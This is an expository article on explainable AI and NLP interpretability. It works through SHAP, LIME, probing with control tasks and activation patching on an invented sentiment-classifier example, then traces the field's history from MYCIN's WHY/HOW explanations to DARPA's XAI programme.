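# Explainable AI as a research field: its growth, its definitions and its relation to interpretability research in NLP

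## What explainable AI and NLP interpretability study: one sentence examined both ways

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that tell people how an AI system behaves and why it produced a particular output. Those people may include the engineers who built the system, a doctor deciding whether to act on its advice, a regulator, or someone whose loan application it turned down. Natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, has its own interpretability research, which developed alongside XAI. This research mostly investigates what language models have learned and how they compute with it. The two fields share methods and researchers, and authors disagree about whether "explainability" and "interpretability" mean different things. The fields are easier to tell apart by the questions their researchers usually ask than by their definitions, as one short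 example sentence can show.

### A trained model and the black-box problem

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs examples through the function and adjusts the parameters until the outputs are close to the desired ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, starts from the observation that developers design this procedure but do not specify what the model learns.

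Take a sentiment classifier, a model that reads a film review and returns the probability that the review is positive. Today such a classifier is usually a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers that a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Parameters stay fixed from one review to the next, while activations change with every review. Each layer adds something to the list it receives. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the list on arrival at layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

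$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

The attention step (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, then transforms each position separately. So in "not a good film", the activations at "good" begin as numbers that represent only that word, and a few layers later they can also encode that "not" came before it.

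People call such a model a black box in two different situations. An outsider sees only what goes in and what comes out. An engineer who has every parameter and activation can look inside, but that access isn't enough to understand the model, because each layer produces hundreds of unlabelled numbers per token. Barez and colleagues also describe how a single unit in the network often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property that researchers call polysemanticity.

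Some researchers avoid the problem by building interpretable-by-design models, which are simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. A model for film reviews could start every review at 0.5, add 0.4 if it contains "good" and subtract 0.2 if it contains "not". Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of such a simple model is the model itself. But this model gives "not a good film" a score of 0.7. A designer can fix that by subtracting a further 0.6 when "not" and "good" appear together, but phrases such as "hardly good" and "not bad" then need their own entries, so the model keeps growing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a linear model is not usefully interpretable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, even though a reader can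 inspect every weight.

The alternative is post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a finished model without changing it. All the methods described below work this way.

Explanations also differ in scope: a local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation for the model's general behaviour. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, contrast a physician, who needs to know why the model produced its output for one patient, with a scientist, who looks for a broader pattern. A good local explanation may be a bad global one because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, features that matter near a particular input may not matter for the model overall, and vice versa.

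The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility causes the most trouble in practice. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation reflects what the model did, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) credits an NLP benchmark called ERASER with separating the two. In ERASER, plausibility meant agreement with the passages that human annotators had marked as reasons, and faithfulness meant how much a passage really supported the model's prediction.

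An explanation can be useful because it is faithful to the model, even when it is not plausible to a reader. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. The explanation of one prediction listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. No human would have offered these words as reasons, so a method tuned to satisfy readers would have hidden the fault. Researchers still conflate faithfulness with plausibility. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared three explanation methods on a sentiment classifier and judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influence the prediction.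 The method that came out ahead picked out words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", which is good evidence of plausibility but rather weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Which words drove the output?

Suppose a review site runs a sentiment classifier over its readers' comments and publishes the share that are positive. A reader writes "not a good film". The classifier gives this comment a 0.1 probability of being positive, but gives "a good film" 0.9. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The film's director wants to know why the comment scored so low. To find out how each word affects the probability, an analyst can mask words (replace them with a neutral placeholder) and run the classifier again.

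| Input | Probability of positive |
|---|---|
| not a good film | 0.1 |
| ___ a good film | 0.9 |
| not a ___ film | 0.3 |
| ___ a ___ film | 0.5 |

The example assumes that masking "not" gives the same 0.9 as removing it. It also keeps "a" and "film" in place throughout, so the attribution is divided between only two words.

The table gives two different answers to the director's question, depending on the starting point. Hiding "not" from the full sentence raises the probability by 0.8 and hiding "good" raises it by 0.2, which counterintuitively suggests that "good" pulled the review down. But adding "good" to the fully masked sentence raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The word's contribution is therefore −0.2 when "not" is present and +0.4 when it is absent.

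The usual way to settle on one number is the Shapley value. It comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a rule for sharing a team's winnings among players who are worth more in some combinations than in others. The words become the players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the words in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

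$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$. In plain terms, one reveals the words in every possible order, notes how much the output moves each time word $i$ appears, and takes the average. With two words there are two orders, each with weight one half:

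$$\phi_{\text{good}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1-0.3) = 0.2 - 0.1 = +0.1$$

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3-0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1-0.9) = -0.1 - 0.4 = -0.5$$

The two scores add up to −0.4, the change from the output with both words hidden (0.5) to the output for the actual review (0.1).

Lundberg and Lee built a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this formula and justify it by three properties. Local accuracy means that the base value plus the scores must equal the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model is changed so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. They show that among methods that explain an output as a sum of one score per feature, only the Shapley values have all three properties. This result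 does not establish that a sum of separate scores is the right form of explanation for a given model, and negation gives a reason to doubt that it is.

We can see why by separating each word's own effect in the table from the effect of combining them. On its own, "good" adds 0.4 and "not" subtracts 0.2. If these effects simply added, "not a good film" would score 0.7, as it did under the readable model above, but it scores 0.1. The remaining −0.6 appears only when both words are present, and it is the closest these numbers come to representing negation. The Shapley formula assigns half of it to each word, so the score for "good" falls from +0.4 to +0.1 and the score for "not" falls from −0.2 to −0.5. The director sees only these two scores, which don't show that the interaction between the words had the largest effect on the result.

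Calculating SHAP scores exactly also takes a lot of computation, because the formula runs over every subset of the words. The number of subsets doubles with each added word, so a twenty-word review has more than a million. SHAP software therefore estimates the scores from a sample of subsets, or uses the structure of particular kinds of model to reduce the computation.

A less visible choice is how to define "hidden". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of such scores, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider the definition of absence often the most consequential decision in a Shapley calculation. An analyst can replace the missing word with a fixed placeholder, as here, average over words drawn from other reviews regardless of fit, or average only over words that are likely given the ones that remain. The last two methods give the same scores only if the features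 are statistically independent, and words in a sentence depend strongly on one another.

In the invented example, deleting words instead of masking them can change the sign of a word's score, even though the classifier and the review stay the same. Suppose the classifier, having seen mostly favourable reviews in training, gives the bare phrase "a film" 0.8 where the masked version got 0.5, and the other three rows don't change. The score of "good", which was positive, becomes half of (0.9 − 0.8) plus half of (0.1 − 0.3), or −0.05, and that of "not" becomes −0.65. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature-attribution method is free of such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report them with the scores.

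Ribeiro and colleagues had published a different approach a year before SHAP, under the name LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A complicated model may be impossible to summarise as a whole and still behave fairly simply close to one input, in the way that a short stretch of a curve looks like a straight line. LIME looks for that straight line. For a text, it

1. represents the review as a row of switches, one per word, all of them on;
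2. turns random selections of switches off and rebuilds the corresponding texts;
3. runs the classifier on each altered text and records the output;
4. gives each altered text a weight, larger the closer it is to the original;
5. fits a simple model to the results, normally a weighted sum of a handful of words, and presents the weights as the explanation.

If $f$ is the classifier, $g$ the simple model and $\pi_x(z)$ the closeness of altered text $z$ to the original $x$, the fitting step makes

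$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2$$

as small as possible, subject to a limit on how many words $g$ may use. LIME never looks inside $f$. It needs only the ability to submit texts and read the outputs, so it works on any classifier, including one that belongs to somebody else. SHAP has a version with the same advantage.

With two words there are only four possible texts, so one can do the fit by hand. Let the closeness weight be 1 for the full review and halve with each masked word. The best straight-line fit is then

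$$g = 0.77 + 0 \times \text{good} - 0.6 \times \text{not},$$

where each word counts as 1 if visible and 0 if masked. LIME would report that "not" lowered the probability by 0.6 and that "good" did nothing. With equal weights for all four texts, the same procedure gives +0.1 and −0.5, the Shapley scores again, though it then estimates the full review at 0.25 where the classifier says 0.1. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights make the two methods coincide in general. Those weights force the line to pass exactly through the fully masked text and the full one. They also objected that LIME's own weights are a matter of rule of thumb, with the consequence that the scores need not add up to the output.

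The weight for "good" is zero because two effects cancelled, not because the classifier ignored the word. "Good" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is absent and lowers it by 0.2 when "not" is present, and the texts containing "not" have twice the weight of those without it. The poor fit is a warning sign. The linear model gives 0.77 for both the fully masked text and "___ a good film", while the classifier gives 0.5 and 0.9. A linear model can't capture "not good" because the effect of one word depends on the other. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a linear explanation may not be faithful to a model that is highly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled texts and showing the result to the user.

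The director learns that "not" lowered the score on every one of these calculations and that "good" did little to raise it. This is useful, since the director would have had grounds to complain if the explanation had instead picked out the director's name or the word "film". The table shows that leaving out "not" would have raised the probability by 0.8, so the word's score of −0.5 does not measure that change. Nor do the scores show whether the classifier was right about the reader's opinion. Sarpong and Commey caution more generally that most attribution scores are statistical associations relative to some chosen reference, and that they become causal effects only under assumptions about where the data came from, which authors seldom state.

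A classifier returns one number, but a chatbot produces running text, so attribution has to be adapted. Shilpika and colleagues score each token of a prompt by comparing the probability of the model's response given the whole prompt with its probability when that token is unknown. To calculate the second probability, they average over every vocabulary token that could fill the gap, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it in context. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. This method addresses the director's question for a different kind of output, again without examining the inside of the model.

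### Does the model represent negation, and where?

An NLP researcher looking at the same classifier is likely to be more interested in the −0.6. It could come from a general mechanism, in which an internal signal marks the next adjective as negated and later layers apply that signal to whatever adjective appears. It could also come from something shallow, such as a learned association between short reviews containing "not" and low ratings. Some such association is probably at work, since the classifier gives "not a ___ film" only 0.3, with no adjective there to negate. The difference doesn't matter to the director, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what the model has learned about English, or whether it will handle "not a bad film" correctly.

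Researchers can learn something about the classifier without looking inside it by testing it on sentences written for the purpose, such as "hardly a good film" and "not only a good film". NLP researchers have long used this method to test grammar. But as Barez and colleagues point out, two models can agree on every test input while computing their answers in radically different ways, one robust and the other relying on a brittle shortcut. Telling such models apart requires examining their activations.

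The oldest common tool for this is the probe, a small, separate classifier that takes the model's activations as input. The researcher runs many sentences through the sentiment classifier, saves the activations at some layer for every word, and labels each word, by hand or by rule, according to whether it falls under a negation. "Good" is labeled yes in "not a good film" and no in "a good film". The probe learns to predict these labels from the activations alone, while the sentiment classifier stays frozen. In its simplest form, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. If it does well on words it has not seen in training, the activations must contain something that correlates with negation.

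In the invented example, the probe is right 95% of the time on a test set where half the words are negated. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) explains why this result is not conclusive. With enough training data and flexibility, a probe may learn the task on its own, using the activations only to identify each word. The paper's remedy is to train a second probe of the same design on random labels. The researcher draws one label at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary and uses it wherever that word occurs. "Good" might always be labelled yes, and "film" always no. These labels follow no linguistic pattern, so the second probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its label.

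Suppose the control probe scores 80%. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity,

$$95\% - 80\% = 15 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The researcher can now say that the activations contain information about negation beyond what this kind of probe could have learned by memorising words. This is a weaker claim than one based on the 95% accuracy alone, because the probe also reaches 80% on meaningless labels, where guessing would get 50%, so memorisation could explain much of its accuracy.

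Hewitt and Liang found that probes with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in selectivity. They probed ELMo, a language model of the period, for parts of speech. A linear probe was right on 97.2% of words and on 71.2% with control labels, a selectivity of 26.0. A more flexible probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was right on 97.3% of words and on 92.8% with control labels, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Selectivity can also change conclusions about where a model represents something. ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would make it easier for a probe to memorise labels there. A researcher who used accuracy alone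 to locate negation could therefore choose the wrong layer.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need a baseline but objects to this control, because fixing one random label per word produces a task unlike any in natural language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control label never changes. The best possible solution to the control task is therefore to memorise each word's label. The objection applies fully to negation, where the real label for the same word can take either value.

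Researchers have since adapted the idea to test for other shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early positions work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes reported at the main layers still beat that control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, and guessing scores 0.5. In a negation study, if negated words tend to come early in a review, the control labels should depend on position too.

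However good the control, a probe leaves one matter completely open, which is whether the model uses what the probe found. Activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer ever reads. Barez and colleagues accordingly treat a probe as a source of hypotheses, to be tested by intervening on the model. Their survey describes one such test, amnesic probing. If $w$ is the direction in activation space along which the probe separates negated words from the rest, the researcher subtracts from the activations $h$ whatever lies along $w$,

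$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top}w}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}}\,w,$$

and lets the model carry on from there. Should the classifier now treat "not a good film" as favourable, the information mattered. If nothing changes, the result is ambiguous, since the model may hold the same information in a second place.

Activation patching, the other main kind of intervention, is a more direct way to answer the "where" question. It copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which for negation works roughly as follows. The researcher picks two inputs that differ only in the negation, here "not a good film" and the same phrase with "not" masked, so that the remaining words keep their positions. The researcher runs the classifier on the masked version and saves its activations, then runs it on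 the negated version and overwrites the activations at one chosen spot, such as the position of "good" after a middle layer, with the saved ones. The later layers then run as normal on the altered activations. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the swap changes the output.

Without any patch, the negated review scores 0.1. With the patch it scores 0.7. The convention is to express this as a share of the gap between the two runs:

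$$\frac{0.7-0.1}{0.9-0.1} = \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 75\%.$$

Researchers currently use the same formula on large language models. For instance, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies it to find the layers and positions involved when a model counts how often a letter occurs in a word. The two runs differ in the word, the letter or both.

The 75% is causal evidence about the model, which the probe could not provide. Changing only the activations at this one spot undid most of the effect of "not". This gives a developer who wants to repair the classifier's handling of negation a place to start looking, but it does not help the director.

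The figure is also easy to over-interpret because it depends partly on the metric. The same patch recovers 69% of the gap when measured in log-odds, the scale that classifiers of this sort usually use before converting the result to a probability. That difference is small, but *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of method for producing the altered input can lead to different conclusions about which parts of a model matter.

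The direction of the swap also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching that restores a behaviour from patching that breaks it. If the positive review counts as the normal case, the experiment above restored a behaviour. It shows that the activations at this spot are *sufficient* to bring back most of the positive score. Testing whether they are *necessary* requires the reverse experiment, which copies activations from the negated run into the positive one, and the two experiments can disagree. Suppose two separate parts of the classifier detect "not", and either is enough to turn the verdict negative. Resetting just one of them in the negated review changes nothing, because the other still detects the "not", so a researcher testing them one at a time might rule out both. Copying either one from the negated run into the positive run, however, turns the verdict negative. Heimersheim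 and Nanda report such duplication in real language models, where a backup component sometimes takes over when an experimenter disables the main one, making the main one look less important than it is.

A successful patch does not necessarily show where the model worked out the negation. Activations in a late layer already reflect all the earlier computation, so patching late enough will recover the entire gap wherever the negation was processed. Patching also does not show what information the transplanted activations contained. The activations at "good" in the positive run may contain the information "not negated", or they may already contain the finished judgement "favourable". One way to distinguish these possibilities is to combine patching with the probe, by patching only the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction and leaving the rest unchanged. If this is enough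 to move the output, there is much stronger evidence that the later layers use the signal the probe found.

These results concern a single pair of reviews. Patching finds the parts of a model that process the difference between the two inputs and misses the parts that process what they share, such as those that recognise the text as a film review. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results don't support claims about inputs that weren't tested. A researcher who has found where the model carries the negation in "not a good film" has to repeat the experiment over many pairs, with other adjectives and other ways of expressing negation, and average the effects before describing how the classifier handles negation in general.

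## Programme records: how explainable AI became a research field

AI programs explained their output to users long before the term XAI existed. The best documented is MYCIN, which Stanford University researchers developed in the 1970s to identify the bacteria causing a patient's infection and recommend antibiotics. Its developers recorded how the explanations worked and what their limitations were. Some forty years later, the US Department of Defense funded a research programme on similar problems, which probably did more than any other event to make explanation a field with its own name.

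### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions by applying rules supplied by human specialists. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives the example of Rule 009, under which a negative Gram stain and a round shape are strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that an organism is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules that could establish its identity. When a rule depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by trying further rules or asking the doctor.

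MYCIN stored all these goals in a tree, along with the rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. Doctors could move around the tree with the commands WHY and HOW. In the consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN moves one step up the tree and prints the current goal, which is to find the organism's category, and Rule 037. The organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, so if the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. A second WHY moves up to the rule that uses the category to identify the organism. HOW moves down the tree and shows which rule established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen.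 For the Gram stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

The tree could also show why MYCIN had not reached some conclusions. In this case, Rule 009 could not apply because the organism was a rod, and MYCIN could display that as a reason for not concluding *Neisseria*.

This took very little language processing. The developers built every rule from a library of 60 parts and wrote an English template for each part, so the program only had to fill in the blanks. The result was faithful, in the sense of the previous section, because the screen showed the rule that the program was running.

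Explanation was not explicitly part of the original plan. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter by members of the project, traces WHY to a debugging command. Edward Shortliffe had added a RULE command that displayed the current rule in LISP code. At the group's weekly meetings, people noticed that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor. This English display was MYCIN's only form of explanation in 1973. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW and the tree. The developers could no longer remember when they first thought of transparency as a goal. They later surveyed 200 physicians, who rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

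### Reasons that the rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. The specialists knew that the drug discolours developing teeth, but nobody had put this into the program, so the WHY command could show a doctor the rule but not the reason for it.

William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN as a doctoral student, studied these gaps systematically. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argues that a link between a finding and a diagnosis compresses an underlying model of disease, and that only this model can justify the link. He wanted expert systems to state three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's rules left implicit: the facts that support a rule, the strategy for choosing what to investigate next, and the structure that relates one disease or finding to another. A student who asks why MYCIN raised hospital infection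 at question fifteen rather than question three needs to know the strategy, which a printout of Rule 037 does not contain.

William Swartout reached a similar conclusion at MIT while working on a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. A program can translate its own instructions into English, but the programmer's reasons for writing those instructions are usually missing from the code. In Swartout's XPLAIN system, published in 1983, a second program wrote the advice program from a model of the medicine and a set of general principles, and recorded each step. XPLAIN could then justify an instruction by tracing it to the principle behind it.

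MYCIN's developers found other faults when they reviewed its poor answers. The program had no memory of the conversation, so users had to spell out every question in full. It also misinterpreted questions, since even a simple one could mean four or five things depending on what the doctor already knew. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) tried to fix part of this with a prototype that rated the complexity and importance of each piece of its causal reasoning and tailored the explanation to the user. Explanation remained an unsolved problem, and Buchanan listed it under directions for future work in *Research on Expert Systems*.

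Clancey later doubted the justifications too. In the 1970s the group had thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls such texts "post-hoc design rationales". They help a later reader work out why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it, but they don't prove the rule correct. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and decided more than a decade later that it listed only the developers' representations of what three doctors knew.

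### A new name, and models without rules

The name "explainable AI" comes from a military training game. In 2004 Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso published a paper on Full Spectrum Command, a simulation for training US Army officers. The behaviour of its computer-controlled soldiers had become complicated enough to confuse the trainees. The paper describes an "explainable artificial intelligence system" that let a trainee ask the soldiers after a mission what they had been doing and why. It presents the system as an extension of the explanation facilities in medical expert systems. The soldiers' behaviour came from a program that people had written, so the system still had something readable to report.

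Deep learning removed that advantage. A developer can record every step a neural network takes, just as MYCIN recorded its goals, but none of those steps corresponds to a statement like Rule 037. Anyone who wants an explanation has to construct one. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the same problem with support vector machines and random forests, two older techniques that also learn from data.

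Researchers were building such explanations before any defence funding arrived. Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* dates one of the best-known methods, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, to 2015. A team in Berlin led by Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek developed it. The method passes a network's output score back through the layers until each pixel or word has a share, then displays the shares as a heatmap. Another method, LIME, followed in 2016.

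In *AI has never been "inherently interpretable"*, Beer and Schulz (2026) reject the common account that early AI was readable and that machine learning then made it opaque. Their subtitle describes the origin of XAI as paradoxical. The journal RESET accepted the article for a special issue on the history of AI. In its *Call for Papers*, RESET invited contributors to test familiar divisions, such as the one between symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules, and connectionist AI, which uses neural networks.

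MYCIN's own records largely support the objection. The explanations existed only because several people spent years building them. They covered the rules but not the code that decided which rule to try, because the explanation routines never read that code. The part of MYCIN that selected a therapy was at first ordinary LISP code, and Clancey had to look for ways to rewrite it as rules before the program could explain it. The chronology is also a problem for the story, since neural networks are older than MYCIN. Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s.

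Each MYCIN rule meant something to a doctor, and the program could display the rule it was using, whereas a single activation in a modern network usually means nothing to anyone. Early expert systems had readable parts and an accurate record of their steps, but making either useful to people took further work. Gunning and Aha write that the early explanations fell short of what users needed.

### What DARPA asked for

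DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, drew up its explainable AI (XAI) programme in 2015, according to XAITK, the website of the programme's software toolkit. David Gunning, the programme's manager, presented the plan to possible bidders on 11 August 2016. Research began in May 2017 and ran for four years.

The programme aimed to help end users, people who depend on a system's recommendations or actions but did not build it. Gunning and Aha give the examples of an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's alerts to pursue and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists six questions that such a user should be able to answer, including "Why not something else?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?". MYCIN's developers had already wanted their program to explain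 why it had not reached a conclusion. The questions about failure and trust went further, because they concern how a system will behave in cases the user has not seen yet.

Gunning and Aha explain that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because the programme was meant to produce explanations that worked for people and to draw on the psychology of explanation. Gunning's plan required each technical team to combine a machine-learning group with a group in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. He expected eight to twelve teams, each costing $800,000 to $2 million a year. Eleven teams at those rates would cost roughly $9 million to $22 million a year, enough to bring together researchers who previously had little reason to work with one another.

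Bidders could take one of three technical routes: modify deep networks so that they learned features with a recognisable meaning, improve models that people can read directly, or explain a finished model from the outside, as LIME does. A chart in Gunning's slides showed why DARPA thought this work necessary. It placed deep learning high on accuracy and low on explainability, decision trees the other way round, and the programme's future methods beyond them all. The slides label the explainability scale "notional" and nobody had measured these positions, so the chart is evidence of what DARPA believed about the trade-off rather than of its size.

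DARPA funded eleven technical teams. They worked on data analytics, where a system picks out events of interest in video, images and text, or on autonomy, where a system learns to control something such as a simulated drone. Three teams worked on both.

| Team | Problem area | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Both | Extra networks that justify an answer, with explanations chosen to suit the user's beliefs |
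| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a model's internal concepts, retold as a causal story |
| UCLA | Both | Structured descriptions of a scene, explained in dialogue |
| Oregon State | Autonomy | A second network that reduces each decision to a few features for experts to name |
| PARC | Autonomy | A layer of human-style concepts over a drone controller |
| Carnegie Mellon | Autonomy | Tracing an agent's behaviour to its training data |
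| SRI International | Data analytics | Visual evidence for answers about images and films |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analytics | Matching single neurons to named concepts |
| UT Dallas | Data analytics | Probabilistic logic models of activities in video and text |
| Texas A&M | Data analytics | Simple models trained to mimic deep ones, on news, social media and images |
| Rutgers | Data analytics | Training examples selected to teach users how the model decides |

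Several of these projects studied the inside of networks. Charles River Analytics looked for places where a network represented a concept that people use, then systematically included or removed the concept and recorded the effect. This resembles the interventions on the sentiment classifier's representation of negation. Raytheon BBN's system combined neurons that respond to wheels and to handlebars into an explanation of why it had called something a bicycle. Unlike most NLP interpretability researchers, both teams then had to turn their findings into something an analyst could use. Language was a minor subject, appearing mostly as the form of an explanation or in questions about pictures. Meanwhile, NLP researchers were setting up their own workshops on what language models had learned.

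### The psychology team and the tests

A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied explanation itself. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists its members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. Clancey had been one of MYCIN's sharpest critics, and he now helped set the standards for its successors.

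The team broke the effect of an explanation into steps that researchers could test separately. An explanation may be good by general criteria and may satisfy the user. It should also improve the user's mental model, or idea of how the system works. A better mental model should lead to better decisions and to appropriate trust, which includes distrust where the system is weak. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a user may like an explanation but still be unable to predict what the system will do next.

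The Naval Research Laboratory served as the government's independent evaluator. With IHMC's help it wrote a framework for experiments under four conditions:

1. users do a task with the XAI system, but see no explanations;
2. they see an explanation for every recommendation or action;
3. they see explanations with parts missing;
4. they use a leading conventional system that cannot explain itself.

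Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. The third helps show which part of an explanation matters, and the fourth shows whether a team gave up performance to make its system explainable. Gunning and Aha insist that no automatic score can substitute for testing with people. In the first phase, though, the teams chose their own test problems and ran the experiments themselves, so the evaluation was less independent than the laboratory's role suggests.

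### What came of the plan

The 2016 slides are strong evidence of what DARPA wanted, because bidders had to write their proposals to fit them. Gunning presented them nine months before the research began, so they are not evidence that explanations help anyone. They are useful for judging the results because they record the original promises, from which later documents depart in places.

Gunning had asked the psychology team for a computational model, software that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be. By 2019, Gunning and Aha's published schedule called for a "theoretical model" instead, which they show only as a diagram of the steps above. The evaluator was also supposed to set common test problems for all teams in the second phase, but Gunning and Aha describe problems that the developers and evaluator selected together.

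The audience also grew. Gunning (2017), in an update to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, already listed medicine, finance and law alongside military uses. By July 2021, Matt Turek of DARPA included developers, policymakers and regulators among the users in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Turek also co-wrote the programme's retrospective, published that year, with three others.

Turek reported several lessons from user studies with 12,700 participants. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and they were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make users perform worse. These lessons are more modest than the hopes of 2016, which makes them more believable, but Turek's summary gives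 no effect sizes. About 85% of the participants took part unsupervised, for instance through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and where few intelligence analysts or drone operators are likely to work.

The individual results cover very different uses. In one study, radiologists saw example scans that Rutgers's method had selected to show how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's actual condition. The explanations succeeded in teaching them how the algorithm behaved, but the result is not evidence that they diagnosed patients better. UC Berkeley used an explanation method to check whether an image classifier was using the right evidence, and accuracy on bird species rose from 82.3% to 85.0%, with no end user involved. Berkeley also found that people trusted a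 self-driving system significantly more if they could give it advice than if it only explained itself. Because DARPA had aimed at appropriate trust, this increase is an improvement only if the system warranted it.

These tasks were too different to determine which of the eleven approaches was best. Turek nevertheless showed the accuracy-explainability chart again, still labelled "notional", with a new curve for XAI techniques above the old ones.

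### Institutions after DARPA

Gunning and Aha, writing in 2019 before the programme ended, mention XAI workshops at the main conferences on AI, machine learning and human-computer interaction. The field got its own conference in July 2023, when the first World Conference on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence met in Lisbon. Later meetings were held in Valletta and Istanbul. XAI papers remained scattered across journals. Clancey's list of the psychology team's papers includes work in *AI Magazine*, the *American Journal of Psychology* and *Applied AI Letters*, which published the DARPA retrospective.

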